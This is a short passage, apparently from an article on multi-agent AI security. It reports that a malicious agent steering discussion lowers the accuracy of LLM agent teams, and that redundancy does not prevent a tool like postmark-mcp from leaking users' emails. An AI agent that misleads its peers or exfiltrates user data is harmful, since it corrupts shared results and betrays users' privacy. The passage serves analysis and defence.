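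The agents also have to answer before they talk to each other. In the undefended GPT-4o-mini teams that Zhou and colleagues tested on common-sense questions, the majority was right 65% of the time after one round of discussion and 42% after three. Adding agents to a shared discussion gives the attacker more agents to mislead. Xie and colleagues found that enlarging a team from three agents to six, with one malicious member steering the discussion, reduced its accuracy on programming tasks from 56% to 31%.

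Redundancy protects against wrong or missing results, but not against leaks. If a user had sent every email through both postmark-mcp and a second tool, the developer of postmark-mcp would have received just as many copies, and the second tool could have leaked the emails too.
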